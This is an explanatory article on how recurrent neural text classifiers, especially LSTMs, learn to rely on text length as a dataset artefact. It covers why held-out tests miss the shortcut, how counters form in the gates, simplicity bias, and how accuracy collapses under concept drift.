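# Concept drift as a test of recurrent text classifiers that rely on dataset artefacts

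## Recurrent classifiers, dataset artefacts and drift

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Developers train it on documents whose class they already know. The classifier may come to rely on a property that correlates with the class in those documents but is irrelevant to the task, such as length. It then works only as long as the correlation holds, and the correlation can easily break down over months or years of use. Researchers have studied this failure with text length in recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time and is still a baseline for many tasks.

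The problem came to light when Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne trained a recurrent network to classify insurance claims as benign or catastrophic, as they describe in *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* (2022). Each claim was a file of written notes. The researchers also wanted to know which risk factors marked out the catastrophic claims. Baillargeon, Lamontagne and Marceau had studied a similar question in *Mining Actuarial Risk Predictors in Accident Descriptions Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), where they trained a network to predict from a written report how many vehicles a road accident involved, then looked at which words carried most weight in the prediction. When the 2022 team looked for risk factors in the insurance claims, they found that the network was relying mainly on the size of the file. Catastrophic claims contained 300 notes on average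 and benign ones 50. The team had noticed this difference when they first explored the data, but they knew of no earlier work warning that a network might exploit it.

The network was not obviously doing anything wrong. File size did predict the class, and Baillargeon and colleagues concede that it may be a legitimate feature, since a classifier that uses it does well on new files of similar sizes. They object that any change in how much people write would invalidate the classifications, and that every explanation of a decision gives the same useless answer, that the file was long. The system's purpose suggests a further objection. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, say that they wanted to give analysts early warning of costly claims. Files presumably grow as a claim drags on, so an early warning has to come while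 the file is still short, when a rule based on length is of little help.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne think the problem is rare in public datasets but more likely in private ones, such as those of insurers and hospitals. They also see a high risk that analysts would not know that length was contributing to a model's results.

### How a recurrent classifier works

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that stands for that token. The network also keeps a vector of its own, the hidden state, and updates it once for every token:

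h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the vector for the token at position t, h_{t−1} is the state before that token and h_t is the state after it. The function f is the same at every position. After all n tokens of the text, a final layer turns the state h_n into a score for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

This design accepts texts of any length, which made it attractive for documents. The state is the same size however long the text is, so everything the final layer can use about the text has to fit into h_n. That includes the text's length, if the state retains information about the number of updates. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design with gates that control its memory, can retain this information, and earlier researchers had already trained LSTMs to count.

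Developers can stack two recurrent networks to handle long documents. In the 2020 work on accident reports, one network combined words into a vector for each sentence, and another combined those vectors into one for the whole report. A file of hundreds of notes has a similar layered structure, and its length can mean the number of notes as well as the number of words.

Training sets the numbers inside f and the final layer. It runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. Nobody specifies which property of the text the network should use. If using the file's size reduces the error, adjustments that make the state track size are as good as adjustments that make it track injuries or lawsuits, and they may be easier to find.

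### Dataset artefacts and shortcuts

A *dataset artefact* is a property of the inputs that correlates with the class in the collected data but is not what the task is about. File size in the insurance claims is an example. Some of the best-documented artefacts come from natural language inference, a task in which a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

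For SNLI, a large public collection of such pairs, paid crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate something. For example, one premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradicting hypothesis was that she was not taking money for any of them. Enough workers did this that "nobody", "no" and "never" became strong signs of contradiction, whatever the premise.

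*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such signs reveal by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should do little better than always naming the most common class, which gives 34.3% accuracy on SNLI, but it reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied genres, it reached between 52% and 54%, against a baseline of about 35%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) repeated the test on SNLI with a small Transformer, a newer kind of network, which reached 61.6% from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. The phrase "nobody is" occurred 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, every time in a contradiction.

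Length is an artefact in SNLI too. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer, and half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often wrote entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise. So public datasets can have the length problem too, though few show a gap like the one between 50 notes and 300.

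Gururangan and colleagues point out that the fault is in the distribution of the sample, which contains too many contradictions of one type and too few entailments that include a negation. Each of these sentences is still labelled correctly, and a hypothesis beginning "Nobody is" may well contradict its premise. Checking the labels one by one will therefore not find an artefact.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that a model has learned and that uses an artefact in place of the task-relevant content. Finding an artefact in the data does not show that a model has learned a shortcut. The 67% figure shows that the hypotheses leak the class, but not whether a model that sees both sentences uses the leak. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those that it got wrong, and ran three leading models of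 the time on both parts. The best model scored 93.4% on the first part and 72.7% on the second. The team concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. That is probably right, but the models may have relied on them less than the gap suggests, because examples that a classifier built on single words and word pairs gets wrong may also be harder in other ways.

What counts as an artefact depends on a judgement about the task. A classifier that relies on file size might satisfy an insurer who only wants to sort closed files for storage, but file size is a shortcut if the insurer wants to catch a costly claim in its first weeks.

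### Concept drift and other changes over time

Let X stand for the text and Y for its class. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of text and class, and one can split it in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes which texts arrive and P(Y) how common each class is. P(Y|X) is the probability of a class given the text, which is what a classifier tries to estimate, and P(X|Y) describes what the texts of a given class are like. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, a study of how different networks age, use these quantities to distinguish three kinds of change:

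| Term | What changes | Example in text |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), while P(Y\|X) stays the same | A news feed moves from sport to elections, but the reader's interests do not change |
| Label shift | P(Y) | After a bad storm season, a larger share of incoming claims is catastrophic |
| Concept drift | P(Y\|X) | The news feed stays the same, but the reader loses interest in sport |

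The news feed is a common example in this literature, and *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) uses it to illustrate both changing feeds and changing readers. Concept drift also occurs in language itself. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*, give the example of "awful", which was associated with words like "majestic" and "solemn" in the 1850s and with "terrible" and "horrible" by the 1900s. An opinion classifier trained on the older texts would misclassify the newer ones, even where the wording was identical.

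The categories overlap. If catastrophic claims become more common but each type of claim still reads as it did before, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. But P(X) also changes, because there are now more texts about catastrophic claims, and so does P(Y|X) for any ambiguous text. For example, a vague note about back pain is now more likely to belong to an expensive claim. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, state that such categories are not mutually exclusive, and Holzinger and Colletti add that different kinds of shift rarely occur alone in practice.

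Researchers use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. In the narrow sense, it means a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and class. *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, by Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, says that the term refers primarily to this. In the broad sense, it means any change in P(X, Y). Cerqueira and colleagues define it this way, as do most existing definitions, according to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026). Authors who use the broad sense usually distinguish "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, in P(X). According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some authors call virtual drift "data drift", and others reserve "concept drift" for slow changes and call a sudden one "concept shift". From here on, "concept drift" means a change in P(Y|X), and "drift" alone means any change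 in the joint distribution over time.

On these definitions, a change in text length can count as covariate shift or concept drift, depending on which features of the text are considered. Suppose an insurer tells its staff to write fewer but longer notes on catastrophic claims. A person who read the whole file would still reach the same verdict, so P(Y|X) has not changed and this is covariate shift. Now consider a classifier that in effect uses only L, the number of notes. A file of 50 notes used to be almost certainly benign but might well be catastrophic under the new policy, so P(Y|L) has changed, and for this classifier the policy has caused concept drift. Baillargeon and colleagues use the term in roughly this sense when they warn that their network is fragile to concept drift because document lengths may change.

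Barboza and colleagues give a general causal account of how the association between two variables can change while the mechanism that determines the outcome stays the same. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severe and mild cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment's effect does not. A model that has learned the earlier link will then make errors.

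Drift also varies in timing. In *sudden* drift, one distribution replaces another at a single point, as when an insurer switches to new claims software overnight. In *gradual* drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the new one supplies a growing share of the texts, as when branch offices adopt the software one after another. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish this from *incremental* drift, in which a single distribution changes continuously, with no clear point dividing old from new. In *recurring* drift, an earlier distribution returns, as might happen every storm season.

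### Why a held-out test misses the problem

The standard check on a classifier is a held-out test, in which the developer trains it on a random part of the labelled data and scores it on the rest. This is a good way to detect a network that has memorised its training examples, but it does not detect a shortcut, because a random split leaves the artefact as strong in the test data as in the training data. If catastrophic claims average 300 notes in the training data, they will average about 300 in the test data, and a rule based on file size will do equally well on both.

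*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that performs well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different one. The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. All three work on test pictures that follow the same pattern, so the test score can't show which one the network has learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, the network's performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to use position.

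In real datasets the artefact is rarely perfect, so a held-out test set contains some examples that go against it, but usually too few to change the overall score much. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a MultiNLI training split of 206,175 examples, of which only 1,521 (0.74%) are entailments that contain a negation word. If a test set has the same proportions, a model that gets every such example wrong loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, and a developer who sees only the overall score is unlikely to notice.

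The held-out score is still a sound estimate of how the classifier will do on more texts of the same kind, but it is not evidence of how the classifier reaches its answers or how it will do once the texts change. Suppose that one classifier relies on the content of the claims and is right 90% of the time, while another relies on file size and is right 95% of the time. A developer who chooses by held-out score will pick the second, but a change in note-taking would ruin it.

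Distinguishing a classifier that uses content from one that uses length requires texts on which content and length indicate different classes. A test set with a shifted artefact contains such texts. In the Amazon review experiment of Baillargeon and colleagues, for example, an LSTM scored 100% on reviews with the training pattern of lengths and 7% on reviews with the pattern reversed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a shift caused by a change of hospital. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

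Like the new hospitals, texts collected after training provide a shifted test set that nobody had to design. Holzinger and Colletti warn that a model may perform well on held-out data from its own period but fail on data from later ones. A drop on later texts does not by itself identify a shortcut, because vocabulary, topics and class balance may all have changed along with length, and any of these changes could lower the score of a classifier that attends to content. Attributing the failure to length requires a test that changes length and as little else as possible. A good score on later texts does not rule out reliance on length either, unless the relation between length and class changed in the meantime.

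## How a recurrent network learns to use text length

A recurrent network does not receive the length of a text as an input, so to classify by length it must build up a measure of length as it processes the text and keep that measure until the end. An LSTM can do this with a single number in its memory.

### A counter in the LSTM's memory

An LSTM carries two vectors from one token to the next: the hidden state h_t, which the final layer reads, and a memory cell c_t. Three gates control the cell. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, and the network recomputes it for every token from the token's vector x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t−1}. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give the equations in this form:

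| Part | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f) | Sets how much of the old memory stays |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i) | Sets how much new content enters |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o) | Sets how much of the memory the final layer can see |
| Candidate | c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t−1} + b_c) | Proposes the new content |
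| Memory cell | c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t | Combines old memory and new content |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t) | Passes the memory on |

Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors component by component.

Consider a single component of the cell. Suppose that training has made the weights feeding it very small and the biases b_f and b_i large. Both gates then stay close to 1 whatever the token is (a bias of 5 gives σ(5) = 0.993). Suppose also that b_c is 0.01, so that the candidate is about 0.01 for every token. With both gates at exactly 1, the equation for the cell becomes

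c_t = c_{t−1} + 0.01

The component starts at 0 and equals 0.01n after n tokens, so it counts tokens regardless of which words the text contains.

If the output gate is also near 1, the final layer receives tanh(0.01n). In the insurance example, with each note as one step, a file of 50 notes gives tanh(0.5) = 0.46 and a file of 300 notes gives tanh(3) = 0.995. The final layer can separate the two with any cut-off between these values. A cut-off of 0.8 would separate files of more than about 110 notes from the rest.

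The increment has to suit the lengths in the data. If it were 0.1, the two files would give 0.9999 and 1.0000, which the final layer could hardly distinguish. Training can adjust the increment because it depends on b_c, a learned parameter.

Real gates never quite reach 1, so the counter leaks. With the forget gate at 0.99, the memory loses 1% of its value at every step, and the total after n steps is 1 − 0.99^n instead of 0.01n. That comes to 0.395 for 50 notes and 0.951 for 300. The total is no longer proportional to length, but it still separates the two files easily. With a forget gate of 0.9, the total would level off near 0.1 within about 50 steps and be almost the same for both files.

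Weiss and colleagues argue that an LSTM can learn and keep such a counter fairly easily because its gates only have to reach the ends of their range. σ is almost flat there, so a small change in the weights or an unusual token barely moves the gate. Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, describes the same advantage by counting the distinct values a state can take when the weights are so large that every gate is fully open or fully shut. The number of values that one component of an LSTM's cell can take then grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas the whole state of a simple recurrent network with k units can take at most 2^k values, however long the text is.

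### Counting with a bounded state

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a leaner relative of the LSTM, has no separate memory cell. A gate z_t mixes the old state with a candidate h̃_t that lies between −1 and 1:

h_t = z_t ∘ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ∘ h̃_t

A weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 also lies between −1 and 1, so no component of the state can grow beyond that range. The simple recurrent network computes h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b), which keeps every component in the same range at every step, so neither design can count without limit.

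Both can still count up to a limit. If a GRU keeps z_t at 0.99 and the candidate near 1, the component holds 1 − 0.99^n after n tokens, like the leaky LSTM counter. This would easily separate 50 tokens from 300, but not 500 from 1,000, which give 0.993 and 0.99996. Weiss and colleagues say that a GRU can learn to count up to some limit encountered in training but will not generalise well beyond it. They add that this solution is harder to find and keep because the gate has to hold a precise intermediate value.

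They tested the difference on two artificial languages. In the first, every valid string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. In the second, an equal number of c's follows as well. The networks had ten units each and had to accept valid strings and reject all others. Training strings contained up to 100 of each letter in the first language and up to 50 in the second. Test strings contained up to about 200 in the first and 150 in the second, and many were invalid by only a letter or two. The LSTM classified 100% of the test strings correctly in the first language and 98.6% in the second, against 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU. Plots of the LSTM's memory showed particular components going steadily up and then down. The GRU had no such clear counters, and it made mistakes even within its training range, accepting strings with one b too many when they had more than 38 a's.

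*LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, by Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), separates performance inside the trained range from performance beyond it. Their networks read strings of brackets and had to keep track of how many were still open. All the training strings had between 2 and 50 brackets. These are the median scores over ten runs:

| Network | New strings of 2–50 brackets | New strings of 52–100 brackets |
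|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| GRU | 100% | 84.4% |
| Simple recurrent network | 41.9% | 7.2% |

The GRU performed as well as the LSTM on strings of familiar length. These networks had three hidden units, but further trials showed that an LSTM needs only one for this task.

The simple network's failure may have been related to its size. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained simple recurrent networks with 128 units to memorise eight symbols, reproduce them two, three or four times as instructed, and then stop. The networks succeeded, and their states encoded the number of steps remaining, up to 32. To check that the networks used this information, Dräger altered the state at the end of one copy to resemble a state with one copy fewer to go. In 94.4% of new sequences, the network then stopped exactly one copy early and reproduced all the earlier symbols correctly.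 Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a similar method on GRUs and LSTMs that had learned to produce as many tokens as they had just seen, from 1 to 20. They found a count in the state that rose as the network read tokens and fell as it produced them, and they confirmed that the networks used this count by copying it from one run to another.

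Most of these tasks require an exact count, and a network that is off by one gets the answer wrong. A text classifier that relies on length only has to place each text on one side of a rough boundary, and the texts in a held-out test have about the same lengths as those in training. A bounded, imprecise counter is enough for this. The LSTM's unlimited counter would make a difference only for texts much longer than any in the training data, so using a GRU instead is unlikely to prevent the problem.

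### Length in sentence vectors

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether networks trained on English sentences, rather than strings of a's and b's, encode length. They trained an LSTM to compress each of a million Wikipedia sentences, 5 to 70 words long, into a vector from which a second LSTM could reconstruct it. They then trained a separate classifier to predict a sentence's length from its vector alone, choosing among eight ranges such as 5–8 or 9–12 words. With large enough vectors, the classifier was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 20.1% for always choosing the most common range.

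This shows that an LSTM reading natural text can store the text's length in its final state in a form that another program can easily extract, but not that every LSTM will. Training a network to reproduce a sentence encourages it to store the length, because the output must stop at the right point, whereas training it to classify does so only if length helps with the classification.

Adi and colleagues also ran their test on a cruder representation, the average of the vectors of all the words in the sentence. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, although they had not expected the average to reveal length at all. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary, so the choice of words was not the main explanation. They favour the explanation that word vectors point in many directions and partly cancel out, so the average vector gets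 shorter as the sentence gets longer and can reveal length without any counting.

### Random texts that differ only in length

Baillargeon and colleagues also used random input to test whether a classifier would learn to use length when it was the only difference between two classes. For each sequence, they drew a length from a normal distribution specific to its class, then filled every position with a vector of 300 random numbers between 0 and 1, roughly the format of ordinary word vectors. The sequences had no content, so any accuracy reliably above 50% had to come from length.

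The classifier was a standard LSTM with a hidden state of 300 numbers and a final layer that read the last state. The team trained it on 10,000 sequences, half from each class, in batches of 32. They made ten passes through the set, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and then tested the classifier on another 10,000 sequences. They repeated this for five pairs of length distributions, from identical to completely separate.

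They described each pair by its *length overlap*, the area shared by the two distributions. If p₀(ℓ) and p₁(ℓ) are the shares of each class that have length ℓ, the overlap is

O = Σ min(p₀(ℓ), p₁(ℓ))

with the sum running over all lengths. It is 100% if the distributions are identical and 0% if they have no length in common.

The overlap also determines the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from length alone, the *length-only ceiling*. Suppose that the classes are equally common. The best possible rule looks at the length of a text and names whichever class has more texts of that length. Its accuracy is

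A = ½ Σ max(p₀(ℓ), p₁(ℓ))

At every length, the larger and the smaller of the two shares add up to p₀(ℓ) + p₁(ℓ). Summed over all lengths, this makes 2, because each distribution sums to 1. The larger shares therefore sum to 2 − O, and

A = 1 − O/2

This table compares the ceiling with the accuracy that Baillargeon and colleagues measured. The third column lists their overlaps, but the ceilings are calculated from the exact overlaps of the normal distributions, which are closer to 53% and 9% in the third and fourth rows.

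| Lengths in class 0, mean (standard deviation) | Lengths in class 1, mean (standard deviation) | Overlap | Length-only ceiling | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2) | 10 (2) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 (2) | 11 (2) | 80% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 (2) | 13 (3) | 50% | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 10 (2) | 20 (4) | 10% | 0.955 | 0.95 |
| 10 (2) | 100 (10) | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last three rows, the LSTM extracted nearly all the information that length could give from random noise, with no hint that length mattered. The team also plotted the final hidden states in two dimensions. The two classes overlapped before training and formed separate groups afterwards. Shrinking the hidden state considerably did not stop the LSTM from learning length, which is unsurprising if a counter needs only one component.

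The second row is the exception. Classifying sequences by whether they had more than 10 tokens would have given about 60% accuracy, but the LSTM reached only 51%. Chance variation in a test of 10,000 sequences is about half a percentage point, so it can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the signal was too weak for this amount of training. Classifiers usually learn by reducing the log loss, which is 0.693 for a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. At 80% overlap, perfect use of length would lower it only to about 0.663. An LSTM of this size has about 720,000 parameters, and it may have lowered its training loss just as easily by memorising some of the noise.

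Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that the problem may appear as soon as the overlap falls below 80%, which they call a statistical red flag. This is a reasonable warning level, but it comes from one network, one training schedule and one quantity of data. They tested no pair with an overlap between 80% and about 50%, so even for this setup the LSTM could start to use length anywhere in that range. With more data, a network might well learn to use the one-token difference that this one did not, so an overlap above 80% does not guarantee that a network will ignore length.

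The setup may also make counting a little easier than real text does. Random numbers between 0 and 1 average one half, so every token pushes the network in much the same direction. Real word vectors have both positive and negative components, so their pushes partly cancel. This difference can't be essential, because the biases supply a constant push whatever the input, and the LSTM in the Amazon experiment learned to rely on length from real reviews.

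Developers can calculate the ceiling before training, using only the lengths and classes of their texts. If the classes are not equally common, they multiply each share by the proportion of texts in its class, then add up the larger product at each length. Accuracy is then less informative. If 5% of claims are catastrophic, a rule that calls every claim benign is right 95% of the time, so length can add at most five percentage points.

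If a model is much more accurate than any classifier could be using length alone, it must use something besides length, but it may still use length too. For example, a classifier that gets 90% of texts right from their content could use a weak length cue to settle doubtful cases.

### Why training favours the easy cue

Length was the only thing the LSTM could learn from the random sequences. Real texts also have content, which a classifier could in principle learn from instead. Research on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules over complicated ones, helps explain why a classifier may still rely on length.

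Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predicted the class perfectly but differed in complexity. A single cut-off on the simple feature separated the classes, whereas on each complex feature the classes alternated in five bands, so a correct rule needed four cut-offs. The team trained several kinds of network, including GRUs, then scrambled features one group at a time to see which the networks relied on. Accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was scrambled, but scrambling all the complex features together did not change the predicted classes. Networks trained without the simple feature nevertheless reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

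The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, always did. Fully connected networks, which have no recurrence, still ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on test data. The team tried many training settings and got the same result. Shah and colleagues also proved that a small network trained by gradient descent must do this on one such dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory and found that models trained on real image datasets also depend on only a few directions in the input.

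Length is a simple feature in this sense once the network has a counter, because a single cut-off on the count is enough. Judging what a text is about usually takes more than a cut-off. For example, a classifier of insurance claims might need to learn that "surgery" matters more if it is the claimant's, and that "lawsuit" matters less after "no". Length is also present in every text, so every training file gives the network some evidence about it, while a telling word may occur in only a small fraction of the files.

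All this assumes that the counter is easy to learn, and there is evidence that it is for LSTMs. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, trained networks on a single example, in which the input was one symbol repeated a certain number of times and the correct output was another symbol repeated equally often. A network could fit this example either by producing as many symbols as it received or by always producing the same output. They trained each network 100 times from different starting points and tested it on inputs up to ten symbols shorter or longer.

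When the example was 40 symbols long, 99% to 100% of the LSTMs learned to count perfectly, and at 30 symbols, 96% or 97% did. At 20 symbols, 70% of LSTMs with an attention mechanism counted perfectly, but only 7% of those without one did. At 10 symbols, no LSTM did. Convolutional networks and transformers nearly always repeated the memorised output, although Baillargeon and colleagues mention preliminary signs that transformer classifiers also use length. Which rules are simple therefore depends partly on the network, and counting is among the simple rules for an LSTM reading sequences of some length.

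The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For a rule p and N training examples, the total cost is

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. The team estimates L(p) from how quickly a network learns the rule, so "simple" here means learnable from few examples. A simple rule has a small L, and an accurate one has a small D. The simple rule is cheaper at first, but its errors add up with every example. The accurate rule takes over once

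N > (L_content − L_length) / (D_length − D_content)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a length rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per text, while a content rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. The switch to the content rule would come at about 16,300 texts. If length were a better predictor and the length rule needed only 0.05 extra bits per text, the switch would come at 98,000 texts.

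Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below or above five, and the digit's colour gave an unreliable hint. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. In a second set of trials, the easy feature was the shape and the harder one was a set of small watermarks that revealed each image's source. Across all the trials, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. The switch was more gradual than the theory implies, and networks used both features for a while.

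This seems to conflict with the networks that kept relying on a 95% feature when perfect ones were available. Shah and colleagues had made sure the networks had enough data to learn the complex features in isolation, but switching to those features may require considerably more. Neither team studied text length, so applying their results to it is an inference, though it fits how LSTMs have handled length itself.

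If the theory holds for text, collecting more data of the same kind will help only where content predicts the class better than length does. In the Amazon experiment, the classes did not overlap in length in the altered training reviews, so length predicted the class perfectly. An LSTM trained on the unaltered reviews, and so mostly dependent on content, got about 95% of similar reviews right. Because the length rule was also simpler, more of the altered reviews would not have led a network to use content instead. Even where content is the better predictor, length may add some information, and a network with enough data would then use both. More data had a similar effect in the watermark trials, where networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermarks, which predicted the class better but would be useless on images from a new source.

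Most real datasets lie between the extremes, because length predicts the class of some texts but not others. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple feature is informative only for certain subgroups. It compares their behaviour to that of a decision tree with several levels. An insurance claims classifier might therefore sort very short and very long files by length, and use the content of the notes only for those in between.

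## Why the classifier fails when the artefact's distribution moves

Training gives a classifier a fixed estimate of what each text length implies about the class. If people later write longer or shorter texts, that estimate becomes wrong. How much accuracy the classifier loses depends on how heavily it weighs length against content and on how text lengths change.

### Adding up the evidence

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let C stand for a text's content and L for its length. The *log-odds* of class 1 are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of class 0. They are 0 if the classes are equally likely, about 2.2 if class 1 has a probability of 90%, and about −2.2 if it has a probability of 10%. Suppose that content and length are independent within each class, so that the long texts of a class have the same kinds of content as its short ones. Bayes' rule then splits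 the log-odds into three terms:

log [P(1|C, L) / P(0|C, L)] = log [P(C|1) / P(C|0)] + log [P(L|1) / P(L|0)] + log [P(1) / P(0)]

The terms on the right are the evidence from content, the evidence from length, and the prior, which depends only on how common each class is. The most accurate possible classifier adds them and predicts class 1 if the total is above zero. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) derives an equivalent formula for any pair of features where one has a stable relation to the class and the other has a relation that varies between datasets.

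When only the lengths drift, only the length term changes. A trained model keeps the old term, so its log-odds are off by the difference between the old term and the new one, which depends only on length. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses this kind of difference to describe concept drift in general and looks for the few features it depends on.

Real texts rarely meet the independence assumption exactly, because longer reviews have room for more telling words. Without the assumption, the length term becomes log [P(L|C, 1) / P(L|C, 0)], which is the evidence that length adds once the content is known. A model that keeps the old term still fails in the same way.

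### Why even an optimal classifier is exposed

Suppose that the classes are equally common, that their lengths follow normal distributions with means of 10 and 14 tokens and a standard deviation of 2, and that content points to the right class 90% of the time. The content term is then 2.2 or −2.2, and the length term works out at L − 12. The optimal classifier therefore goes by content if a text is within 2.2 tokens of 12, and by length if it is shorter or longer than that. This table compares it with three others, before drift and after the two classes have swapped lengths:

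| Classifier | Before drift | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 90% | 90% |
| Optimal combination | 93% | 49% |
| Combination with content at half its proper weight | 91% | 30% |
| Length only | 84% | 16% |

The optimal classifier gains three percentage points from length but loses 44 when the lengths swap. Because it is already optimal for the training data, better training on the same data would not prevent this loss. The classifier that gives content half its proper weight is less than two points behind the optimal one in a held-out test, but 19 points behind it after the swap.

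Trained networks tend to rely too much on shortcuts. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured how much more networks rely on a shortcut than is optimal. They generated data with two features. One predicted the class correctly 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, but they scaled it up in the input to make it easier to extract. Linear models stayed fairly close to the optimal classifier. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to make a network rely too much on the easy feature, and deeper networks relied on it more. With strong enough scaling, networks relied more on the easy feature than on the better predictor. The team did not test recurrent networks, but a count that grows with every token could well be an easy feature.

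Networks may use a shortcut even if they have no statistical reason to. If content always settles the class, the content term is infinitely large and the optimal classifier ignores length. Yet *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) points out that models trained in the ordinary way rely on shortcuts in such tasks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small network without recurrence. In its data, the class depended only on whether two of the inputs had the same sign, while a third input merely correlated with the class. The network learned the third input first, which hindered it from learning the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples, where the third input matches the class, and 0% on the others.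 The proof requires non-aligned examples to become vanishingly rare in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if these examples keep a constant share, the network eventually learns the rule too, but keeps using the shortcut.

A classifier relies more on the artefact when the content gives weaker evidence of the label. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, varied this noise in news articles on four topics. They mislabelled some of the training articles, then inserted a marker word that usually matched the assigned label, even when that label was wrong. The errors weakened the link between content and label but not between marker and label.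 In the test articles, the marker always indicated a wrong topic. An ordinary classifier got 81% of these articles right when all its training labels were correct, but only 31% when a quarter of them were wrong.

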